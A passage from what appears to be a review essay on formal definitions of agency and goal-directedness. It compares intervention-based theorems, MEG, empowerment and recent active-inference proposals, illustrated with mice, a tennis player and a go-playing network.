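There are also new theorems on the causal side, but they go in a different direction. Levine describes one by Richens and Everitt, which shows how to learn what an agent believes from how it responds to interventions. Suppose an agent has to choose between an antibiotic and an antiviral drug without knowing whether a patient's infection is bacterial or viral. An experimenter gradually raises the share of bacterial cases and tells the agent the current share. If the agent switches to the antibiotic at 60%, it must consider the two drugs equally good at that point, which means it thinks the antiviral is 1.5 times as likely to cure a viral infection as the antibiotic is to cure a bacterial one. The theorem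 extends this method to whole causal models. An agent that does nearly as well as possible under every intervention in a large family must, in effect, have an approximately correct causal model of whatever affects its utility.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a companion result for agents that can achieve many goals, each a sequence of smaller ones. As Levine explains, an algorithm can recover the environment's transition probabilities from such an agent's policy. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of smaller goals per sequence, so sequences a hundred times as long make it about ten times smaller. In that paper, a deterministic policy isn't meaningful evidence of a world model. For McGregor and colleagues, by contrast, some goal and set of beliefs uniquely specifies the behaviour of any deterministic system. These results connect flexible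 competence with knowledge of the world, but they don't connect the causal definition with MEG or optimization power.

The evidence about uses is weaker. Researchers used the causal definition to identify a possible incentive problem in content recommenders, and Everitt and colleagues used their measure to compare language models. Jørgensen and colleagues treated countries as agents, which could make it unnecessary to simulate every citizen, but they describe the example as a proof of concept. There is less evidence that optimization power and the Bayesian test are useful. Several definitions have some use, as we would expect under the second reading, but most of the applications are still demonstrations.

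Some of the papers also share authors. Tom Everitt worked on the causal definition, on MEG and on the measure of how fully systems use their abilities. Jonathan Richens co-wrote both *Discovering Agents* and the paper arguing that agency depends on the frame. Researchers who work on several definitions probably don't think that accepting one means rejecting the others.

### The definitions of 2025 and 2026

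Recent proposals have not converged on one definition, and even two that start from active inference differ. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) argues that existing definitions conflict because some require an agent to be unpredictable while others describe it as an optimizer, and an ideal optimizer is predictable. It instead draws on living things and takes their fundamental goal to be maintaining themselves.

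Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, require an agent's actions to come from its beliefs and desires, follow rationally from its understanding of the world, and be explainable by its internal states. They measure agency by empowerment, the greatest amount of information that an agent's choice of action could carry about what it expects to observe next. Empowerment is 2 bits if four actions reliably lead to four different observations, and 0 if they all lead to the same one.

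Empowerment measures control, not the pursuit of any particular goal. A mouse that wanders left and right at random, but knows where each move will take it, has an empowerment of 1 bit and an MEG of 0. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit on both. It makes more sense to treat the two as measures of different properties than as rival measures of one, because the wandering mouse has options but isn't using them for anything. If they measured the same property, one of them would have to be wrong about this mouse.

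*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) gives a working definition of an agent that includes a goal, a memory and something that generates a policy. The definition covers systems that keep track of conversations, pursue their users' objectives and adapt to feedback, which would include many assistants built on language models. It excludes a robot that follows a preset path. Under Kagan and colleagues' test, whether such an assistant could be an agent depends on whether new text in its prompt changes its rules or is only an input to them. The same question made it hard to apply the causal definition to language models. The working definition avoids this problem partly by leaving a lot open, including what it means to satisfy a goal.

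The recent papers do agree that goal-directedness isn't enough for agency. Wilson and colleagues say so directly. *A Matter of Time* defines the two separately. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* lists goal-directedness first, followed by switching goals, generating goals and a final level at which the agent itself determines its actions. The papers disagree about what to add, but many of their proposals involve some ability to adapt or anticipate. This partly supports the second reading, since the papers divide the subject up instead of settling on one definition of the whole.

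Work on goal-directedness itself is more cumulative. Jørgensen and colleagues combine the causal definition with the idea of judging a model by its predictions. Heylighen's attractor account is close to Flint's, and Cool and colleagues report that several older criteria, including persistence and reaching the same end by different routes, follow from it. Arghal and colleagues add evidence from inside the system to tests of its behaviour, but say there is "no established methodology" for attributing goals reliably.

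### Mixed answers

The three readings can each be right about a different part of the subject. Doing better than chance at reaching a result is fairly well understood, at least for a simple series of decisions, because several measures of it are nearly the same. The concept of adjusting when one's actions stop working is less finished. Researchers still need to specify what counts as part of a policy, how quickly a system has to adjust, and how to score one that adjusts badly.

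Whether a system has a goal may be more definite than which goal it has. The tennis player who always wins quickly is clearly trying to win, even if nothing in her behaviour or her head determines whether she is trying to win quickly. Jørgensen and colleagues describe a related dependence, defining an agent only relative to a stated utility function and a stated idea of rationality. Their definition gives a precise verdict once both are fixed, but they give a case in which a group counts as a collective agent under some ideas of rationality and not under the usual one.

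A broader test could also revive the idea of a single concept. Mirrored boards didn't reconcile the verdicts on the go network, because it still won half its games. But suppose we tested it on a huge number of boards, each scrambling the positions of its stones in a different way. The network would win on the ordinary board and play roughly at random on nearly all the others, so its MEG for the whole collection would be close to 0. A player who could work out each scramble would keep a high score. None of the papers makes this calculation, but the result suggests that MEG and the causal definition would give largely the same verdict on the network if the evidence included enough changes to the effects of its moves.

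Somebody would still have to decide which changes the test should include. A person can learn to play on a mirrored board, but probably couldn't play if every nerve signal went to the wrong muscle. People would fail the test too if the range of changes were wide enough, and the thermostat would pass if the range were narrow enough.
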